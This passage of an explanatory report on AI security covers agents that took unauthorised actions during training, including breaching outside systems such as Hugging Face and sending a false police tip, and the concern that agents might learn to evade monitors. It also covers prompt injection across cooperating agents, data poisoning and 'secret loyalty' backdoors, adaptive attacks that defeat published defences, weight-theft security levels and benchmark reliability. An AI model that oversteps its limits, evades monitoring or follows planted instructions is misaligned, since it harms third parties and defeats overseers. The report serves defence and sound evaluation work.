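Restrictions on one agent may fail when it works with others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can also affect A. They recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges and requiring every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

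Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected separately by CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, which contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither agent acted on the instruction. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction. The notification agent messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

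The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Their remedy splits each request into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions contain material from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model never gets the data. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately and zero with the remedy. On AssetOpsBench, the remedy lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

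This approach works for agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each agent takes orders from only one other. The researchers leave open how to protect agents that exchange messages as equals. Protection would also be harder when agents have different owners. The insurer's provider can make its own agents keep instructions and data apart, but if a garage starts using an agent to negotiate repairs, the provider can't control how that agent handles what it receives.

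## The case for stronger protection of the most capable models

A developer whose model interests a foreign intelligence service needs far more security than a baseline written for everyone provides. Restricting the claims assistant's tools, for example, doesn't stop a spy from copying the model behind it. A second argument for stronger protection, which gained force in 2026, is that highly capable agents can break into other organisations' computers while their developers are still testing them.

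*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) makes the best-known case for guarding weights. It covers only frontier models, those that match or exceed the most advanced of their time, and only the theft, copying or imitation of their weights. A thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, because they fill terabytes and most people who work with them never need to read them in full. An engineer can, by contrast, memorise a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into.

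### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the security level (SL) of the weakest attackers who could plausibly carry out the attack it prevents. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has the defences from SL1 and SL2.

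The table's SL5 example comes from a later draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
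| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the developer's own employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL2, a disgruntled engineer with authorised access could copy the weights, and the developer might find out only from the logs. SL4 and SL5 address some of the same attackers, including intelligence agencies, but SL4 covers standard operations, which an agency can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is for developers who expect to be among the few targets for which an agency saves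 its best people and unpublished methods.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed much more about bribery, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers and the abilities of the strongest states. The lower security levels therefore have firmer support than SL5, the highest. RAND argues that the published record probably understates the danger, since states keep their best operations secret and victims often take years to discover them. That is plausible, but the same gaps in the record make it hard to test whether any particular SL5 measure is needed.

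### Where developers stand

RAND offers its security levels as guidance, not as a compliance regime, so a developer that claims to have reached SL3 is assessing itself. As of 2024, several AI companies had published frameworks that promised security to match each model's risks, but RAND found that these did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures.

Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the group behind the SL5 draft, said in a May 2025 talk called *Security* that no company's level was public. Based on her dealings with the companies, she informally guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. Her guess may have been generous, because she also said that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's SL2 measures rule out. As evidence of the insider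 problem, she cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

Outsiders have trouble checking such estimates because a developer can't safely publish the details of its defences. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine them, but the SL5 draft doesn't require one for secure premises, and the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager can approve the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. An insurer choosing a model should ask who confirmed the developer's security level, and treat an unconfirmed level as only a claim.

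### What the SL5 standard adds

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

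Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53 because high-security organisations already use that catalogue and could adopt the additions easily. An overlay also shows exactly what SL5 changes. Their overlay is stricter than NIST's outline for predictive AI, which mostly adds suggestions. For example, control SC-29 in SP 800-53 calls for a variety of technologies but lets the organisation choose the components. The SL5 draft requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers at every connection between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. The catalogue covered nearly everything except the construction of buildings, for which the group drew on US intelligence standards for rooms that hold secret material.

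The model's weights stay in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs there, and engineers can't experiment with code interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights fill 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who had defeated every other defence would still need 200 days to send the weights out, even if nobody else used the connection. The draft leaves each developer to set the cap, and the method stops working if the model's legitimate output is nearly as large as its weights.

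**Networks.** The enclaves belong to a wider SL5 network that can link several sites but has no connection to the internet. Researchers can run less thoroughly checked experiments on this network in confined environments. The insurer's claims assistant couldn't query a model on such a network. This matters less to the developer Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, because its models would be worth more for in-house research than for sale to customers.

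Every staff job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Custodians of the weights, who have the highest level, go through interviews and intensive monitoring and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a custodian.

Equipment that can access protected information stays in "Red Zones", which have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices and normally no windows. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The computers that run the protected models also need shielded racks, because states can extract information from the electromagnetic signals that electronics emit.

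Developers can't buy everything on this list yet. The draft calls for AI chips that keep their memory closed to their host computer, even if an attacker controls that computer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection still depends on the host's main processor. Changing a chip design takes years, so Thiergart and colleagues want developers to approach chip makers well before the chips exist.

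The group is cautious in saying what only governments can supply. Its main example is staff vetting. A private company can interview referees and search the records that the law lets it see, but it may need classified contracts, government information or a new law to screen its staff against a determined state. The US government and its contractors can also use stronger encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency and a programme of trusted chip suppliers. Other developers would need government cooperation to use either. Thiergart said more bluntly in her 2025 talk that SL5, unlike the lower levels, required industry and government to work together. Nevo, first author on RAND's study, proposes a national programme for this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

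Even a perfect enclave would protect only part of what a rival wants. Rivals also want research ideas, such as a better training method, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. A cap on outgoing data would not stop such a leak, because the idea can fit in a few lines. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to these ideas.

### Tampering

RAND's levels address theft, but *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that a spy who alters a model may do more harm than one who copies it, because customers continue to trust the altered version. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Developers can often detect sabotage with performance tests, but subversion is harder to detect. It includes political bias, backdoors and what they call "secret loyalties", in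 which a model pursues an attacker's aims across many situations without a trigger.

In the paper's main scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a coding model that companies across the United States use. The model adds subtle flaws only to software that looks American, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. The developer finds out nine months later. By then, banks and government agencies can't tell which of their recent code is safe. Because the banks all used the same model, the attackers didn't have to break into each one.

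The evidence for such a scenario is uneven. Banerjee and Aarne cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that the developer of DeepSeek R1 used for training. This was a real attack by one person, but it only let users bypass the model's safety rules, which is much cruder than selectively sabotaging American software. Banerjee and Aarne also infer from Souly and colleagues' experiments that a small number of samples may poison a model of any size, although the experiments covered only a limited range of sizes. They accept that current models lack the abilities that secret loyalties would require.

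There is also a case for protection against tampering that doesn't depend on secret loyalties. Thiergart argued in 2025 that sabotage would remain a danger even if China caught up with American developers. A country with an equally good model has little reason to steal a competitor's model but a strong reason to slow that competitor down. The reason becomes stronger if models begin to do much of AI research, because a delay of a few weeks could then be hard to make up. This seems to me the better of the two arguments, since it doesn't assume that one side stays ahead.

 

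Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence:

- securing the machines on which developers train and run models
- checking the training data and recording where it came from
- testing the finished model and examining its weights
- monitoring the model in use, in case the other three have failed

They consider all four underdeveloped, and they want US intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure with authorised attacks. The SL5 draft already addresses some of these areas. It requires outside data to be held in an isolated staging area until it passes screening for malicious content. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against a sophisticated attacker, so developers can meet this requirement without getting the protection it is meant to provide.

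### When the agent causes the breach

Thiergart and colleagues also worry about misaligned models, whose aims differ from their developer's, and treat them as a kind of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specific to this threat yet, but they expect defences against spies to help. In 2026, developers learned what agents could do to other people's systems without being instructed to.

According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. The writer counts over 80. About half of the incidents affected outside parties, including Hugging Face, the Australian government's Medicare portal and several companies that the developers didn't name.

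Some of the failures were mundane. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the agents. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for its incidents. It had misunderstood an arrangement with an evaluation partner, so test machines had a live internet connection even though the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Checking the connection before the test could have caught this. A network built to the SL5 draft would have had no such connection, which supports the view that defences against spies also help to contain agents.

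Developers were also slow to discover or report some of the incidents. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

### The ten practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, particularly had in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The practices fall into five stages. The examples for the later stages come from a summary in the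 National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Send any network access the agent needs through a monitored gateway |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Make sure agents can't interfere with the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence; 6. Stopping unwanted activity | Pause similar agents as well as the one at fault |
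| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Working with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Tell the organisations whose systems the agent compromised |

Much of this is ordinary incident response, but other parts would be unusual in a plan for conventional software. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security settings. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a training run begins. Investigators who use AI to analyse the evidence should cross-check its findings with models from a different family.

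Recovery is also harder when an incident happens during training, because the model may learn from whatever the developer does next. If the developer penalises an agent each time a monitor catches it leaving its test environment, the agent might learn to stay inside, or it might learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Developers still have to work out how to design such procedures.

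The agencies call these events "SI control incidents". In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set on the task or undermine human oversight. A cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or its information, so an event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent makes a payment without permission. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

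Prompt injection falls outside the definition of a control incident because an attacker's instruction still counts as an instruction, even when it is hidden text in a repair invoice that makes the claims assistant email customers' records to a stranger. If the assistant emailed the records without any such text, perhaps as a quick way to finish a task, that could be a control incident. The agencies apply the same reasoning to a model with a planted backdoor, so the poisoned coding model in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario would also fall outside the definition.

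The distinction helps investigators, who would look for an attacker in one case and a fault in the agent's training or restrictions in the other. It is less useful at the start of an incident, when the insurer's response team wouldn't yet know why the records had gone out and would have to cut off the assistant's access either way.

The co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells security services, argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect the organisations that agents harm. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The recommended practices include monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but they don't list the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts in another company's systems. The writer also wants potential victims to keep their own logs for longer. Companies typically keep them for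 90 days, so one that heard about a breach after 84 days would have six days left to save the evidence.

The advice on logs is good, regardless of what Mitiga sells. The broader criticism is partly fair. The agencies do consider victims, telling developers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders, notify affected parties and share timelines with them. But these steps all depend on the developer, and the guidance contains little advice for an organisation that suspects someone else's agent has broken into its systems. That organisation would have to use ordinary incident response guidance, which NIST has not yet updated for AI.

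### The cost of high security

Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to frontier systems to spare smaller developers the expense, and RAND excludes models whose weights aren't critical to protect, so nobody is proposing SL5 for the developer of the insurer's free scanning model. For the few developers still covered, the largest drawback may be slower research.

In 2025, Thiergart described the difficulties of stronger protection. US security clearances take too long for the industry, and many of its technical staff aren't American citizens. Dividing information into strict compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. Engineers also don't want to move to remote data centres. The SL5 draft deals with some of these objections by permitting secure offices in cities, private vetting and faster experiments outside the enclaves.

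The proposal doesn't solve the problem of training one model at several sites. Enclaves can't connect to each other directly, so staff would have to carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible. If only one developer adopted these rules, it could fall behind its competitors. In her talk, Thiergart suggested that governments could compensate developers with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

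The Task Force proposes that developers prepare early and impose the full restrictions later. This is a sensible compromise, because a developer can order chips and build secure rooms without slowing its researchers. But the developer must recognise in advance when it will need the restrictions. If imposing them takes six months and a spy copies the weights in the fourth month, the developer can't get the weights back.

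High security also conflicts with publishing a model's weights. Publication lets the insurer run a model on its own machines without sending doctors' letters to another company, and lets independent researchers examine the model directly. But a developer can't recall a published model, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of one. It wants developers to consider, before they publish, whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. That depends partly on competitors. If another company is about to release an equally capable model for anyone to download, an expensive enclave only briefly delays public access to those capabilities.

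Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the need to protect the model against tampering. An insurer that downloads the weights still has to know that nobody poisoned the training data or replaced the file.

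## How far security benchmark scores can be trusted

The provider of the claims assistant might advertise an attack success rate of 1%, but the insurer wants to know whether a fraudster who keeps trying will get through. Supporters of benchmarks treat a low rate as evidence that getting through would be hard. Critics point out that the rate usually comes from attacks written before the defence existed, whereas a determined attacker studies the defence first. The critics have the stronger evidence on determined attackers, though this doesn't make the scores useless.

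### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A claimant can submit a hundred doctored invoices for very little money, so a success rate that sounds reassuringly low could still leave the insurer more likely than not to lose.

A test in which no attack succeeds also leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. If that rate were 1%, 300 independent attacks would still all fail about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Testers who see 300 failed attacks can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit. For the 949 attacks that GPT-5.5 resisted without CaMeL, the limit is about 0.3%, and it applies only to attacks of the same kind.

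Repeated attacks on a model are rarely independent in practice. A model may be easy to deceive in some situations and almost impossible to deceive in others, where repeating an attack achieves little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded against Anthropic's model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and over 99% with 100.

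Many attacks are also near copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. At its worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 test tasks against new attacks, compared with 11 for the other. The sample was small, and the researchers chose tasks that were already easy to attack, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They think the tools found a few tricks that worked and kept rewording them.

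The same problem affects a measured attack success rate of zero. If 300 attacks are rewordings of five tricks, the test is closer to five trials than to 300, and five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In competition figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of the attempts worked, but only 1,179 of the participants ever succeeded. The insurer should worry most about that minority and about anyone who learns from failure, whose hundredth attempt is more likely to work than their first. The simple formula tends to overstate the danger from an attacker who repeats the same trick and understate it for one who learns.

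### Adaptive attacks

In an experiment from January 2025, US government researchers measured how much learning helps attackers. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the NIST centre that later drafted AI 800-2, describes tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings, so a fraudster might not need to know much about the insurer's own system.

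CAISI also repeated attacks for five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As with Opus 4.5, repetition helped the attacker, but less than it would have if the attempts had been independent.

That model is long out of date, but a broader study later in 2025 reached the same conclusion. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and one was a commercial Google product. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

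Their automated attacks repeatedly generate attack texts, test them on the defended model, score the results and use the scores to produce better texts. In one version, the researchers trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when the attacks succeeded. In another, a language model repeatedly altered the most promising texts. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

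| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording reminds the model what the user asked for | Over 95% |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for malicious text | Over 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% to 95% for MELON |

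Some of the increases were large. The ordinary AgentDojo attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two of the prompting defences. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, and the adaptive attack raised this to 96%. MELON, one of the secret checks, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this check, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

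On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants did even better, succeeding in all of them between them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power. They also gave the attacking program each filter's confidence that a text was malicious when they tested the filters. A fraudulent claimant would have neither advantage. The researchers wanted to establish whether these defences could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend, and they accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. They didn't test designs such as CaMeL that restrict what a deceived agent can do.

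Researchers had already seen this pattern in image recognition, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that a program misidentifies it. They used variants of known attacks to break many defences soon after publication, including ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017. Training a model on a fixed set of altered images didn't protect it against new ones, but generating new attacks throughout training did help. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well now than image defences were a decade ago. Testing language models is also harder, because a thorough test still needs skilled people, whereas algorithms that needed little computing power could attack image programs better than any person.

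### Figures in system cards

Developers publish many of their security results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. The company also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

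According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Opus 5, released in July, 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. On the same benchmark, they succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. A shared test makes this a fairer comparison than most, but Anthropic, whose model came first, helped develop the benchmark with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

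A single model's scores can also vary widely with the test conditions. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and later covered the browser agent based on Opus 4.8.

| Model and task | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Not comparable |
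| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing the web | Rate per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

A company could truthfully advertise Opus 4.6 with an attack success rate of 0% or 78.6%. The figures for graphical interfaces would matter to the claims assistant only if the provider let the model operate the insurer's software through the screen. In the browser test, Anthropic's safeguards stopped almost all the attacks that succeeded without them. The insurer's provider should find out whether access to the model includes those safeguards.

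Even the same company's tests change over time. Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in its browser extension without safeguards. The higher rate for Opus 4.8, 31.5%, is probably due to a harder test rather than a less secure model, since VentureBeat's table shows newer models doing better than older ones on the later test.

How a cheaper model compares with frontier models depends on the test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. On a Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly in graphical computer use. Anthropic ran most of these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

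OpenAI reports robustness instead of an attack success rate. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If robustness means the share of attacks that fail, the second figure corresponds to an attack success rate of 2.87%. That is close to Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts and about 14 times its rate of 0.2% for a single attempt. Neither comparison is valid unless the companies used the same attacks and counted attempts in the same way. OpenAI's April tests of GPT-5.5 used only attacks the company already knew, directed at the model's connections to outside services.

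An independent organisation can avoid some of these problems by testing everyone's models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that Gray Swan published in December. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, so their rates were presumably above 2.5%. Opus 5 had scored 2.0% in July, but Gray Swan's site refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, so a change of version may explain the difference.

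A vulnerable model can get a perfect score if a benchmark leaves out the attacks that work on it. The security company PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% result contradicts that claim, but both results show that zero successful attacks on other benchmarks didn't mean Carbon was immune.

### Faults in the benchmarks

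Programs that check whether an attack worked contain mistakes. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, partly to fix bugs in its standard scenarios, and Costa and colleagues corrected some of AgentDojo's results when they tested FIDES. Researchers have examined AgentDojo more closely than most benchmarks, so less popular ones may contain undiscovered errors.

AI judges introduce other errors, so Nasr and colleagues checked their own successful attacks by hand. Shaik and colleagues analysed more than 715,000 automated verdicts on small models. Most of their tests scored a harmful answer as 0, an unclear one as 0.5 and a safe one as 1. Unclear verdicts dominated. A model could get 0.5 for answering a dangerous request with gibberish, which showed only that it couldn't handle the request.

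Security benchmark scores partly measure a model's competence. If the insurer's free scanning model ignored a hidden command because it was too weak to follow any command, the provider couldn't expect a more capable replacement to ignore it too. A model's failure to follow the test's instructions can also make it look worse. In a multiple-choice test of bias, one model often wrote words such as "Okay" instead of choosing a letter and scored close to zero.

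A model can also score misleadingly well if its training data included the test, and some developers deliberately train their models on known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests as already "saturated" by the company's latest models, which score too well for the tests to be informative. The old tests can't show whether the models have become more secure in general or have only learned to resist those particular attacks. OpenAI responded by training an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

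*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including tests for bias and toxic language as well as security. Of these, 81% tested only predefined, known risks, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Thirty-six distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

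An attacker who makes the claims assistant send a harmless email does much less damage than one who makes it send the customer database. CAISI's 57% average combined attack goals that differ this much in severity. A provider could therefore lower its average by stopping the harmless emails while leaving the database just as exposed.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting scores by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests for hateful content and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about three times higher for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also about 42 times as common, so by this formula users would get it roughly 130 times as often as hateful content. The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from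 its formula. The idea is sound, but it works less well for security, because fraudsters will send more of whatever attack succeeds.

### What scores are good for

The best argument for benchmarks is that they catch regressions, changes that make a system worse. A provider can run the same attacks on the claims assistant before and after every update. If the attacks' success rate rises from 2% to 15%, the provider has a reason to stop the release, even if neither figure predicts what a determined fraudster would achieve. This comparison requires the test to stay the same, so the provider needs to keep an old set of attacks alongside the new ones.

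Bad scores are more trustworthy than good ones. If attacks on a model succeed 94% of the time within 15 attempts, an insurer can reasonably reject the model, because a real attacker could use the same methods. A low attack success rate shows only that these testers rarely succeeded with the attacks they tried.

Rankings can be informative even where the absolute scores aren't. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. This pattern would be surprising if resistance depended only on which tricks each model happened to recognize. It supports CAISI's view that comparative tests can help buyers choose between models, but it doesn't establish that small differences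 matter, such as the one between Argon's 2.3% and Carbon's 2.5%.

A good score means more if the benchmark's maintainers withhold the attacks, as Gray Swan does, and replace them regularly. The test still isn't adaptive, because an attack that worked on other models in a contest may not be the best attack on the claims assistant. The provider would still have to pay skilled people who fully know the product's defences to attack it.

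### Comparing scores with real breaches

None of these studies compares benchmark scores with later breaches, though that is the evidence an insurer would most want. Researchers could record the scores of many deployed products, follow them for a year and count how often prompt injection caused real harm. They would have to adjust for how many outside documents each product processed, which tools it could use and how attractive it was to criminals, since a secure product at a large bank might suffer more breaches than an insecure one at a small charity.

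A study of whether benchmark scores predict breaches would need many products. If 1% of products with good scores and 2% of those with bad scores were breached each year, researchers would need about 2,300 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Companies would also have to notice and report the breaches, and many providers would change their models before the year was over.

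A cheaper study could start sooner. An independent team could take 30 products with known scores, spend the same amount of money and time attacking each one, and record how long it took to cause a specified kind of harm. If products with better scores consistently lasted longer, buyers would have good reason to use the scores when choosing a supplier. If not, they should spend less time comparing percentages and more time examining what a product can do after an attack succeeds. The study would use hired attackers rather than criminals, but it would test buyers' assumption that a low score means protection against someone who keeps trying.

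## How to divide the duties among developers, service providers and users

When a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the claims assistant email out customers' records, at least four parties could have reduced the harm: the model's developer, the service provider that built the assistant, the insurer, and the clerk who opened the invoice. There are good reasons to assign a duty to whoever can fix the flaw, whoever chose to deploy the system, or whoever acts on its output, but each approach can put the duty on a different party.

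Only the developer can retrain the model, and one improvement protects every product built on it. This fits the NCSC's view that the makers of AI components should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. But the developer can't fully fix prompt injection and may not know that a customer has connected its model to a database of doctors' letters.

The deployer knows how the system is used, because it chose the task, the data and the tools. It also gets the benefit. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had misstated its bereavement policy. The customer didn't have to find out who had made the chatbot's model. Holding the deployer responsible is easier for victims, but it can leave a deployer answering for a backdoor it had no means of finding.

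The clerk has the last chance to stop a bad payment. She can phone the garage to check an account number, which the model's developer can't do. But she can't see hidden text and may approve requests out of habit.

CoSAI, an industry coalition hosted by the standards body OASIS, assigns accountability according to how independently an agent acts. It uses six levels, from L0 (the agent only provides information) to L5 (the agent makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards). At L0 and L1, a person starts every action, so the organisation using the agent is accountable. At L2 and L3, a person approves plans or watches the agent work, and accountability moves to the company that built the application. At L4 and L5, the supplier of the agent platform shares accountability.

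The claims assistant would fall under several levels. A summary a clerk requests is L1, an email she approves is L2, and a receipt the assistant sends by itself within fixed limits is L3. The insurer would therefore be accountable for the summary, and the service provider for the email and the receipt. This principle is sensible because a company that removes a human check should take on the work of that check. However, it conflicts with another CoSAI rule, that each component should have exactly one accountable party, because L4 and L5 have two.

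### Who the parties are

The main documents use different names for the parties, and "provider" is the most confusing term. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can be a provider when it places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. In the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, four of the five roles are some kind of provider. The matrix is a free catalogue of controls for AI systems that run in the cloud, and its October 2025 edition had 243 control objectives. The Alliance issued guidelines for version 1.1 in June 2026, and *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) announced the update in July.

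The least familiar role is the orchestrated service provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) define it as a company whose platform integrates models into a business's systems and governs them there.

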